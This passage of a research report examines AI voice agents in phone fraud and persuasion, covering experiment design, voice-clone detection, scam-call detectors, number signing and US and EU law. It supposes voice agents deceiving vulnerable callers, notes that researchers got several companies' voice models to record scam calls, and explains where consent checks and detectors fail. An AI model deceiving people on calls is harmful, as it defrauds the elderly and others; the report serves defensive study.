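The human callers should have a reason to try hard, such as a bonus for each success. OpenAI's comparison with humans is hard to interpret partly because an AI system can do worse than experts and still outperform the people who staff a call centre. Including both experts and ordinary callers would solve this problem.

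The tests should mainly measure what people do, such as reading out a code or transferring part of a bonus, rather than whether their opinions change. Researchers should also have people rate the conversations for manipulative techniques, to tell whether a successful call worked by deceiving someone.

A follow-up call some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. In fraud tests, it could also show whether people who gave away harmless information the first time are easier to deceive the second time. Tests of AI companions would need to run for months rather than for one conversation.

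An average can hide a higher risk in some groups. If a voice agent deceives 5% of all adults but 30% of those who are over 80 and live alone, a test with a few dozen such people would probably miss the difference. Researchers would therefore need to recruit extra participants from groups they expect to be vulnerable, including older people and heavy users of companion apps. They should also test in several countries and languages, given how differently people in India responded to Gemini.

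Developers would have to test more than the model's polite default version, which few criminals would use. A realistic test would include the system prompts that sales companies write, versions with further training, and versions that generate several replies and choose the most persuasive.

Finally, the test needs to estimate exposure, meaning how many people stay on the line. Suppose that criminals place a million calls, 150,000 people stay on the line and 16.5% of them comply, which makes 24,750 victims. A more persuasive model that raises compliance to 20% adds 5,250 victims. A cheaper or more natural-sounding model that doubles the number of people who stay on the line, at the original compliance rate, adds 24,750. A test that starts when the participant is already listening would detect only the first increase. To estimate the second, researchers need to count everyone they dial, including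 those who don't answer or who hang up at once.

### How many people it would take

Detecting moderate differences in compliance requires large groups. Take the 16.5% of people in the survey of scam calls who said they would comply or were unsure, and suppose a new voice model raises this to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists (the significance level). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

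(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.165 × 0.835 + 0.20 × 0.80] ÷ (0.20 − 0.165)² ≈ 1,900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Compliance with the new model, compared with 16.5% | People needed per group |
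|---|---|
| 18% | about 10,000 |
| 20% | about 1,900 |
| 25% | about 350 |

With groups as small as the survey's, about 111 people each, a test can reliably detect only a rise from 16.5% to about 32%.

The comparisons in the previous table require at least six groups: manipulative, honest and neutral voice agents, manipulative and neutral text versions, and human callers. With 1,900 people in each group, the study would need 11,400 participants, only slightly more than Google DeepMind recruited. Comparing voice with text requires larger groups because the neutral group's result must first be subtracted from the manipulative group's for both voice and text, so the comparison includes random variation from four groups instead of two. If compliance were similar in all four, each would need about 3,800 people.

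These figures count only people who take part in a call. In the government-impersonation test by Yu and colleagues, about 32% of the older people the researchers tried to reach responded. At that rate, 1,900 conversations per group would require trying to reach about 6,000 people, or about 36,000 for all six groups. That is a lot for a university but not for a large AI developer.

### How far an experiment may go

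An ethics committee would not let researchers test a voice agent by having it steal people's savings. Akbulut and colleagues describe inducing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, which is why their participants could lose only a small bonus. Even with more participants, such an experiment can't show how people would act if their savings were at stake. Someone who risks a dollar on an invented fund might be far more careful with a pension, or might be just as careless when a caller claims that the pension is in danger.

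Researchers can make tests more like a real scam in several ways, each with a drawback. Using invented personal data is safe, but people give it away too easily. If researchers warn people months ahead that they will get a test call, they can ask for real information, but the warning may put people on guard. Calling people without warning is the most realistic option. When Yu and colleagues did this, they already knew a good deal about the participants' health and could contact them afterwards.

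Distress calls are the hardest case to test. If researchers cloned a daughter's voice with her consent and had it beg her mother for money, the mother would spend several minutes believing that her daughter was in danger. Stopping the test before any money moved would not prevent that, and an explanation afterwards would not undo it. The results matter most for people such as those with memory problems, who may also be the least able to give consent or understand the explanation.

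Debriefing can also conflict with follow-up surveys. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants immediately with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. This protects people, but any later survey would measure the combined effect of the conversation and the debriefing. OpenAI debriefed participants after its one-week survey, so it could measure how long the effect lasted, but this left people under the model's influence for a week. That may be acceptable for a hypothetical party preference, but it would be much harder to justify leaving someone with a false belief about their medicine or bank account.

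Companies that already make calls could supply some of the missing evidence. A lender or charity could run a randomised trial of an honest voice agent on its usual calls and share the results with the model's developer. This would measure persuasion with real money at stake, without exposing anyone to a new kind of harm. It could not measure the effect of lies, so an estimate for fraud would also need smaller, safer experiments on deception.

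## Detecting synthetic voices and manipulative calls

Someone who answers the phone may want to know whether the voice is synthetic, whether the caller is who they claim to be, and whether the conversation is manipulative. The answers can differ, as these four invented calls show.

| Call | Synthetic voice? | Who they claim to be? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dentist's voice agent reminds a patient of an appointment | Yes | Yes | No |
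| A human fraudster poses as the patient's bank | No | No | Yes |
| A woman who has lost her speech rings her son, using a clone of her old voice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A salesman from the patient's real broadband company invents a deadline | No | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag the dentist's agent and the mother but miss both manipulative calls. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that companies already sell software that changes call-centre workers' accents, and personal synthetic voices for people who are about to lose their own.

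*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature that checks a caller's identity without analysing the voice. It queries the contact's own phone to find out whether that phone is making the call.

### What listeners can hear

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the software behind the fake Biden call. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. In another, 300 people heard single clips, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The clips averaged about five seconds.

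When a real voice was paired with its clone, the typical listener judged the two to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. In the other experiment, listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, an average of 64%. Guessing would average 50%.

A clone was therefore fairly good at passing for a particular person, but the listeners were comparing strangers' voices. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better and might notice more, although fear might make differences harder for her to notice. The listeners in the identity experiment also didn't know that some voices were AI-generated.

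*VIPBench* (2026), a larger test with 1,290 listeners, found clones less convincing. The average same-speaker judgement was 0.59 out of 1 when a clone was paired with the person it imitated, compared with 0.26 for real recordings of two different people. The tests used different speakers and recordings, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

Listeners did somewhat better with older synthetic voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people spotted about 73% of the fakes. Studies differ on which mistake listeners tend to make. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners consistently tended to label clones as human, whereas listeners in the scam-call survey by Heiding and colleagues mistook most human voices for AI.

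The lowest score comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?*, in which 22 people judged 16 openings of scam calls and got only 37.5% right. Human speakers and generic AI voices delivered the same scripts. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written "ums" into the shared scripts. The test used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so peculiarities of those four voices could explain why people did worse than chance. The study is better evidence that these cues are unreliable than that people generally do worse than chance.

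Hearing more speech may help people detect a cloned voice. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This advice still needs testing on live calls, because the clones in the study repeated what real people had said spontaneously, while a voice agent composes its own answers.

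Training has been less promising. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped listeners only slightly in the 2023 experiment. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

### How automatic detectors work

King explains that an automatic detector has two main parts. A feature extractor turns the recording into numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers to score how likely the voice is to be real.

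Older detectors use features that engineers designed by hand, such as measures of how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Newer detectors use representations that large neural networks such as wav2vec 2.0 learned from many hours of real speech. Developers then train a classifier on recordings labelled real or fake, with the fakes coming from known generators. Many of the best systems combine the scores of several detectors.

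These detectors mostly pick up tiny traces left when a generator produces the final sound wave, rather than a flat tone or an odd pause. King describes an experiment in which researchers passed real speech through neural audio codecs, which compress sound and rebuild it with a neural network. A detector trained on the results could also recognise fakes from a speech generator that used such a codec, so it had evidently learned to detect the codec's traces rather than flaws in the speech.

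A detector can also learn accidental features of its training data. In two older test collections, the real recordings had longer silences at the start and end than the fakes. A detector could score well just by measuring those silences, but that method would be useless on a phone call.

The usual measure of a detector is the equal error rate, which *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) defines using two kinds of error. If the detector accepts every recording that scores above a threshold, then:

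- the false acceptance rate is the share of fake recordings that score above the threshold
- the false rejection rate is the share of real recordings that score below it

Raising the threshold makes the detector accept fewer fakes but reject more real voices. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real voices rejected. At an equal error rate of 3%, the detector accepts 3 of every 100 fakes and rejects 3 of every 100 real voices.

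Researchers find this threshold after they know which recordings are fake, but a phone company must choose one in advance. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector that best separated real from fake speech in one part of the competition would have accepted everything or rejected everything at many plausible thresholds. A simple rescaling of its scores largely fixed the problem, but the equal error rate alone would not have revealed it.

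### Good scores that don't carry over

ASVspoof is a series of competitions for detecting fake speech. The latest, ASVspoof 5, attracted 53 teams. The real speech in its data came from almost 2,000 people who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. None of the 16 kinds of fake speech in the final test had appeared in the training data.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers' first report, found that two detectors that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data had equal error rates above 29% on the new test. The best teams limited to the competition's own data got the rate below 15%, while teams that could also use large pretrained speech models did much better.

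After the competition, Wang and colleagues tried four of the five best detectors from this second group on other collections.

| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone set | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake set | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild: celebrities and politicians, from social media and video sites | 6.9–14.7% |

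The detectors did worse on decade-old fakes than on new ones, so better voice generators can't be the main explanation for their errors. The detectors had adapted too closely to the real and fake recordings in ASVspoof 5.

More varied training data can help. The nine versions of a detector in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) had equal error rates of 2.5–8.5% on the In-the-Wild recordings. But a detector that does well on one collection can do badly on another. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data. Its error was as low as 2% on In-the-Wild but at least 21% on another collection, Codecfake.

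### Phone lines, noise and new generators

Fake speech is difficult to detect in phone calls because compression discards fine detail, including some of the traces that distinguish it from real speech. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector that used 36 acoustic measurements. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression in the test didn't match its training. The rate for a version that used only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it was higher to begin with.

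Modern call software can also make real people sound synthetic to a detector. Neural codecs compress speech and then rebuild it with methods similar to those used by voice generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that this compression sharply reduced detectors' accuracy, most of all in detectors trained on codec-processed real speech as a substitute for fakes.

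Calling apps' attempts to remove noise can cause a similar problem. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after software had cleaned them up. To study these effects under realistic conditions, *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sent speech through Zoom and other platforms, producing about 600 hours of recordings. A detector trained on such recordings should work better on calls, at least on platforms that process sound in similar ways.

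Unfamiliar generators are harder to prepare for, because developers can't train a detector on a generator that doesn't exist yet. King calls this the hardest problem in the field and notes that some detectors fail even on slightly altered versions of generators they were trained on. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5. The rate varied more with the kind of fake (0.5% to 7.7%) than with the type of compression (2.9% to 4.5%).

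Phone companies already use voice detectors despite these problems. The South Korean carrier LG Uplus checks live calls for synthetic voices and needs about five seconds of audio, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. The company trained the system on about 3,000 hours of call data, which should make it better suited to phone audio than a detector trained on audiobooks.

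### Watermarks

Developers can make their synthetic voices easier to recognise by adding an audio watermark, a signal that people can't hear but software can detect. King describes one system, WavMark, which uses a neural network trained to keep the watermark readable after compression, added noise and filtering.

A reliably detected watermark shows that the audio came from a generator that adds it, which could help a developer confirm that someone used its service for a scam call. The watermark doesn't show who placed the call or whether the caller lied.

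A missing watermark shows very little about whether a voice is synthetic. The voice may be human, it may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or the watermark may not have survived the phone line. Suppose 90 of 100 AI calls come from law-abiding companies whose generators add watermarks, and 10 come from fraudsters whose generators don't. A detector that caught every watermark would flag all 90 lawful calls and none of the fraudulent ones.

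Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services without watermarks unless every generator adds them. Watermarks are therefore more useful for labelling calls from companies that want to disclose their use of AI than for finding criminals. King also says it is hard to know how many commercial products use watermarks.

### Judging the conversation instead

A detector that analyzes what the caller says can flag a human fraudster without flagging a dentist's AI voice agent. It also doesn't need to account for how realistic a synthetic voice is, because a fraudster still has to ask for money or a code.

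LG Uplus combines this approach with its voice check. According to GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), software on the phone turns speech into text, and a small language model judges whether the conversation looks like voice phishing. The company trained this model on anonymised records of real crimes from the police and the national forensic service. If the call looks fraudulent, the phone sounds an alert and shows a warning.

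Google's Scam Detection also works during the call. If a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* states that, to protect privacy, all the analysis takes place on the phone, which keeps no audio or transcript. The feature is also off by default, and when someone turns it on, it beeps during calls to notify the other person.

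Scam Detection never analyses calls with saved contacts. This protects private conversations, but a scammer who fakes both a relative's number and voice could avoid the analysis. The identity check that Lynch and colleagues describe is meant for this case, though both people must use Google's phone app.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Scam Detection has expanded to Pixel phones in 12 countries and to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. It supports the claim that the warnings work with a survey of test users and one man's account of a suspicious call. Neither measures how many scams the feature misses or how many harmless calls it flags. In South Korea, Samsung and all three mobile carriers offer similar warnings that also analyze calls on the phone (Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*).

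### Results from the laboratory and the field

*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works from the sound, without a transcript. It gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. That would leave time for a warning, since the AI scam calls in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment lasted 109 seconds on average.

In a test on 320 conversations, the detector scored a randomly chosen scam higher than a randomly chosen harmless call 99.5% of the time. But the conversations were scripted dialogues read by synthetic voices, and half were scams. The 99.5% also applies to scores for whole conversations. The researchers had not trained the detector specifically to recognise scams early, so its first score could be much less reliable.

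False-alarm rates depend heavily on the model and the test. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), commercial language models had an average false-positive rate of 24% on Korean calls, which specialised training reduced to 2%. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) used a harder test of 76 harmless conversations that opened like scams. The system wrongly flagged five (6.6%, margin of error 2.8% to 14.5%) and had the most difficulty with conversations that began with a wrong number.

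The most informative field figures come from KT, another South Korean carrier, which launched its service in January 2025. After two months, KT reported 90.3% accuracy, based on 1,528 flagged calls that it could verify. As Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* points out, KT didn't publish how often it flagged legitimate calls. The 90.3% seems to be the share of these warnings that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many scams the system missed.

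Outside evidence confirms only some of the warnings. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*, 392 of the flagged calls came from numbers on a police blacklist or involved someone impersonating police or prosecutors. KT multiplied these 392 cases by the average loss of 41 million won to estimate that it had prevented 16 billion won in damage. The estimate assumes that every recipient would have lost as much as the average victim, but many would have hung up anyway.

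KT's false alarms included ordinary calls about bills and payments. These calls can resemble fraud because lawful debt collectors also talk about money, deadlines and consequences. A detector trained on fraud may also miss manipulation by a legitimate business. A salesman who invents a deadline may sound like any other salesman, and the software cannot check whether the deadline is real.

KT has since added two checks on the voice itself. One looks for signs of AI, and the other compares the caller's voice with recordings of known phone fraudsters (Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*). The comparison can identify a human criminal only if their voice is on file.

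### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 calls are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless calls:

- **Correct warnings:** 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, so 47 or 48
- **False alarms:** 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

Roughly four in five warnings are wrong (199 of about 247). Accuracy can also mislead, because the detector classifies about 98% of all calls correctly, while software that never gave a warning would be right 99.5% of the time.

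The false-positive rate makes a large difference. The table keeps the 50 fraudulent calls and the 95% detection rate.

| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 657 | 93% |
| 2% | 199 | 81% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 9% |

KT reports that nine in ten warnings are correct. For that to be true, the detector could flag only about 1 in 2,000 harmless calls, a much lower rate than in the laboratory tests. However, KT's figure covers only calls it could verify.

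Fraud may also be rarer than in this example. KT analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and estimated that it had prevented losses of 71 billion won. If it again assumed 41 million won per case, the estimate represents about 1,700 cases, or 1 in 8,400 calls. At that rate, a detector that flags 2% of harmless calls would raise well over 100 false alarms for each scam it caught. The real share of scams must be higher, because the estimate leaves out those that KT missed or couldn't confirm.

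Skipping calls from saved contacts makes each warning more likely to be correct. If 8,000 of the 10,000 calls come from contacts and none of those are fraudulent, the detector analyses 2,000 calls, of which 50 are scams. It then gives 39 false alarms and the same 47 or 48 correct warnings. SK Telecom, the third South Korean carrier, also skips registered business numbers, according to Financial News (2025).

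The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a warning. The man in Google's example hung up on a caller who claimed to be from his bank, then checked his account in the bank's app. If the warning had been wrong, he would have lost a few minutes. But people who get four false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the warnings. False alarms can do more harm when a bank acts on them. Some South Korean banks can block withdrawals after KT flags a call, so a false alarm could stop someone from paying their rent.

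## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

A detector can warn someone only after the phone rings. Other safeguards act earlier, when a caller clones a voice or dials a number, or later, when the victim tries to send money. Most published figures show how widely companies use these safeguards, but very few show how much fraud they prevent.

### Companies that supply the voice

To imitate a particular person, a caller first needs software that will clone that person's voice from a recording. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six cloning services in March 2025. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of them failed to take basic steps against cloning without permission.

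The four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked the testers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice (IT Brew, 2025). ElevenLabs still relied on this 14 months after its software was used to make the fake Biden call. Publicly available audio was enough to make a clone (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Descript had the testers record themselves reading a consent statement, but Consumer Reports considered this easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat better, but not reliable. Some of these services may have changed their checks since.

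A stronger check requires the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and compares that recording with the voice to be cloned, much as xAI does with its passphrase. A fraudster who has only a clip from a grandson's social media account won't have a recording of him reading the new sentence. But they might generate one with a less careful company's clone, or avoid the check by running a freely available model on their own computer. Unless nearly every service has such a check, fraudsters may just switch to one that doesn't.

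OpenAI's preset voices in ChatGPT prevent cloning, but they don't stop a caller from claiming to work for a bank. According to FBI figures for 2025, victims lost about four times as much to AI-related customer or technical support fraud as to distress scams with cloned voices, though not all of the support fraud happened by phone.

Models can also refuse to help with fraud, but only if they recognise it. A bank's real fraud department phones customers about suspicious payments and asks them to confirm details, and a fraudster can give a voice agent nearly the same instructions. Heiding and colleagues were able to record scam calls with voice models from OpenAI, Google and four other companies.

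The company that runs a model has information that the model lacks during a single call. It can check who pays for the account and notice when one customer's agent claims to work for three different banks in a day. To spot such patterns, it has to analyse its customers' calls, which a clinic or a law firm may not accept. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how well the monitoring works, because a count of closed accounts doesn't show how many fraudulent callers the company missed.

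### How phone companies verify a number

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the victim's screen, which makes people more likely to give away personal data. American phone companies try to prevent such fakes with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls digitally. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes how it works:

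1. The caller's phone company receives the call, along with the number that the caller wants to display.
2. The company gives the call a level of A, B or C, depending on how much it knows about the caller and the caller's right to use that number.
3. It puts the number, the level and its own name into a small digital record and signs the record with a secret key. The record travels with the call, together with the location of a matching public key.
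4. The company that delivers the call uses the public key to check that the record really came from the company it names and that nobody has altered it.
5. The delivering company can then take the result into account when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

To sign calls, a phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved organisations. The certificate expires, so the company has to show periodically that it is still authorised.

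The next table shows what the three levels mean and how common they were in August 2026. The figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells anti-robocall software, and hundreds of phone companies that use it supplied the data.

| Level | What the caller's phone company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
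| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three shares add up to 47.5%, but TransNexus puts the total share of signed calls at 54.8% and doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, roughly half of all calls arrive with no signature to check.

### Why a verified number can belong to a fraudster

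Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a phone company in the name of a small business and rents a number from it. The phone company knows its customer and issued the number itself, so it can correctly give every call an A. The signature remains valid even when the fraudster's voice agent claims to be from the victim's bank, because it shows only that the caller may use the number on the screen, not that the caller is human or honest.

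The levels are somewhat informative, since C calls were about five times as likely as A calls to be robocalls. But A calls are so common that they still include many robocalls. TransNexus' figures imply about 5 robocalls with an A, 2 with a B and 6 with a C in every 1,000 calls, so roughly two in five signed robocalls had an A, the highest level. Some of these will have been lawful, because not all robocalls are scams.

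Phone companies can also assign the wrong level. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls an A although the caller had no right to the number displayed. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of them in August. Across all companies, the proportion was 62% or 71%, depending on which of TransNexus' totals one uses. These ten companies therefore seem to assign the top level at least as freely as the rest. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so a careless one has little reason to look closely at its customers.

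TNS (2026), another company that sells protection against robocalls, reports that 85% of calls between the largest American carriers had verified signatures in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call loses its signature when it crosses an older part of the network. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the possibility that some companies route calls this way to hide that they signed them.

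In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each level and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections. Phone companies would also have to check the owners, finances and legal record of any company that passes calls to them. These checks would start at least a year after the FCC publishes final rules. In July the FCC (2026) proposed tightening the database in which phone companies must register before others may accept their calls. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

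Removing a few companies could stop many illegal calls. The FCC cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conference-call company that also tracks robocalls, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined. The database had 10,872 registered phone companies in April 2026, and checking them is far easier than checking the customers behind 471 million phone lines. But the owners of a banned company can register a new one, which is partly why the FCC wants to know who they are.

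None of these figures measures how many people STIR/SHAKEN has saved from fraud. Researchers could estimate this by comparing losses among customers of similar carriers that adopted signing at different times. Even if STIR/SHAKEN were fully adopted, fraudsters could still call from numbers they had rented legitimately.

### American law on AI calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the ruling covers wholly synthetic voices as well as clones of real people's voices, and that the law can apply even when a live agent is on the line.

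The ruling makes it illegal to have a voice agent call a list of strangers, even if the calls are honest. This limits how many people are exposed to such calls, and violations are easier for regulators to prove than fraud because they don't have to show that a call deceived anyone. But the ruling does little to deter criminals who are already committing fraud, particularly if the police can't find them.

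The ruling became easier to challenge in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin* that federal district courts need not follow an agency's reading of a law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke discusses the AI ruling among the FCC decisions affected. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that the change makes no difference to AI callers, because the Act itself names artificial voices. A company could argue that a voice agent's replies are not prerecorded, but the Act covers voices that are artificial or prerecorded, so the company would also have to show that a machine-made voice isn't artificial, which seems hard to do.

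In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, weakened a related rule by rejecting the FCC's requirement that people agree in writing to telemarketing calls with artificial voices. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026) explains that oral consent is now enough in that circuit. Disproving a company's claim that someone agreed in an earlier conversation is harder than asking the company for a signed form.

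American law requires consent for robocalls, but the FCC does not seem to have adopted the AI disclosure rule it proposed in 2024. The rule would require companies to disclose their use of AI both when they ask for consent and on each call, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes First AI-Generated Robocall & Robotext Rules*. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would also define AI-generated calls and protect uses that help disabled people make calls.

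The main dispute in 2026 was over loosening the consent rule. On 31 August the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, on mobile phones without consent. The group argued that campaigns could reach voters in more languages, that polls would become more accurate, and that the current rules restrict free speech, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Its president also wanted political calls to be treated like calls about parcels and bank accounts, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026).

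Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of calls that mimic familiar voices. The petition would have left laws against voter deception and intimidation in place, but those laws apply to what a caller says, so someone has to hear a false message and report it. The consent rule makes a call without consent illegal before anyone answers it.

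An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order and that asking for comments was routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have granted the request before the elections on 3 November. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 that require disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign messages. A campaign that calls voters in those states may therefore need their consent under federal law and also have to disclose its use of AI under state law.

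### The EU's ban and its disclosure duty

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

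A voice agent that talks pensioners out of their savings would clearly meet these conditions, but the agent with the invented broadband deadline might not. It uses deception and may change the customer's decision, but a regulator would have to argue that two years on an overpriced plan is significant harm. The harm might count as significant if the company had done the same to 100,000 customers. Ordinary consumer law prohibits misleading sales tactics by humans or machines, and may be easier to apply.

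The disclosure duty in Article 50 has no such threshold. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Developers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) sets out the rest of the timetable:

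- Generators of synthetic audio must mark their output in a way that software can detect. The deadline for systems already on the market before August was 2 December 2026.
- Anyone who uses a deepfake of a real person, which includes a cloned voice, must disclose it.
- Breaches of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but this does not affect the disclosure duty or the existing bans in Article 5.

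In spoken conversations, an AI system may introduce itself with "I am an AI-powered assistant", but "I am a digital assistant" is too vague, according to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The system must identify itself as an AI at the start of the conversation and should do so again during long ones. It must also answer clearly when someone asks whether it is an AI. AKOS bases this on the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but should shape how national authorities enforce the law, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

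A recognisably robotic voice can make disclosure unnecessary, because listeners already know they are hearing a machine. The developer has to consider the people likely to receive the calls, including older people and children. Few current voices would qualify, because listeners often mistake synthetic voices for human ones and human voices for synthetic ones.

The Commission's draft guidelines required a label on deepfakes that sound like a real person, even if nobody means to deceive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026). A company that licensed a celebrity's cloned voice for sales calls would still have to disclose it. But the Act exempts personal, non-professional use of AI, so a woman who has lost her speech can ring her son in her cloned voice without a warning at the start.

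Four months is too short to tell whether the disclosure duty has changed what callers do, let alone how people respond. Regulators could check compliance fairly cheaply by answering a sample of AI calls and asking each caller whether it is human.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Rules that require AI callers to disclose that they are not human mainly affect law-abiding callers, because a fraudster who impersonates a bank will ignore them. The evidence on how much disclosure affects law-abiding callers is mixed.

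In the loan renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was an AI cut sales by about 80%. Labels on written text seem to have much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

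The two results are compatible. A good written argument can still persuade people who know an AI wrote it, but people on the phone can hang up before they hear the argument. Customers in Luo and colleagues' study did end calls sooner when they knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosure may therefore reduce how long people listen more than it reduces the effect of what they hear. The tasks also differed, since a loan has to be repaid, while agreeing with a policy commits people to nothing.

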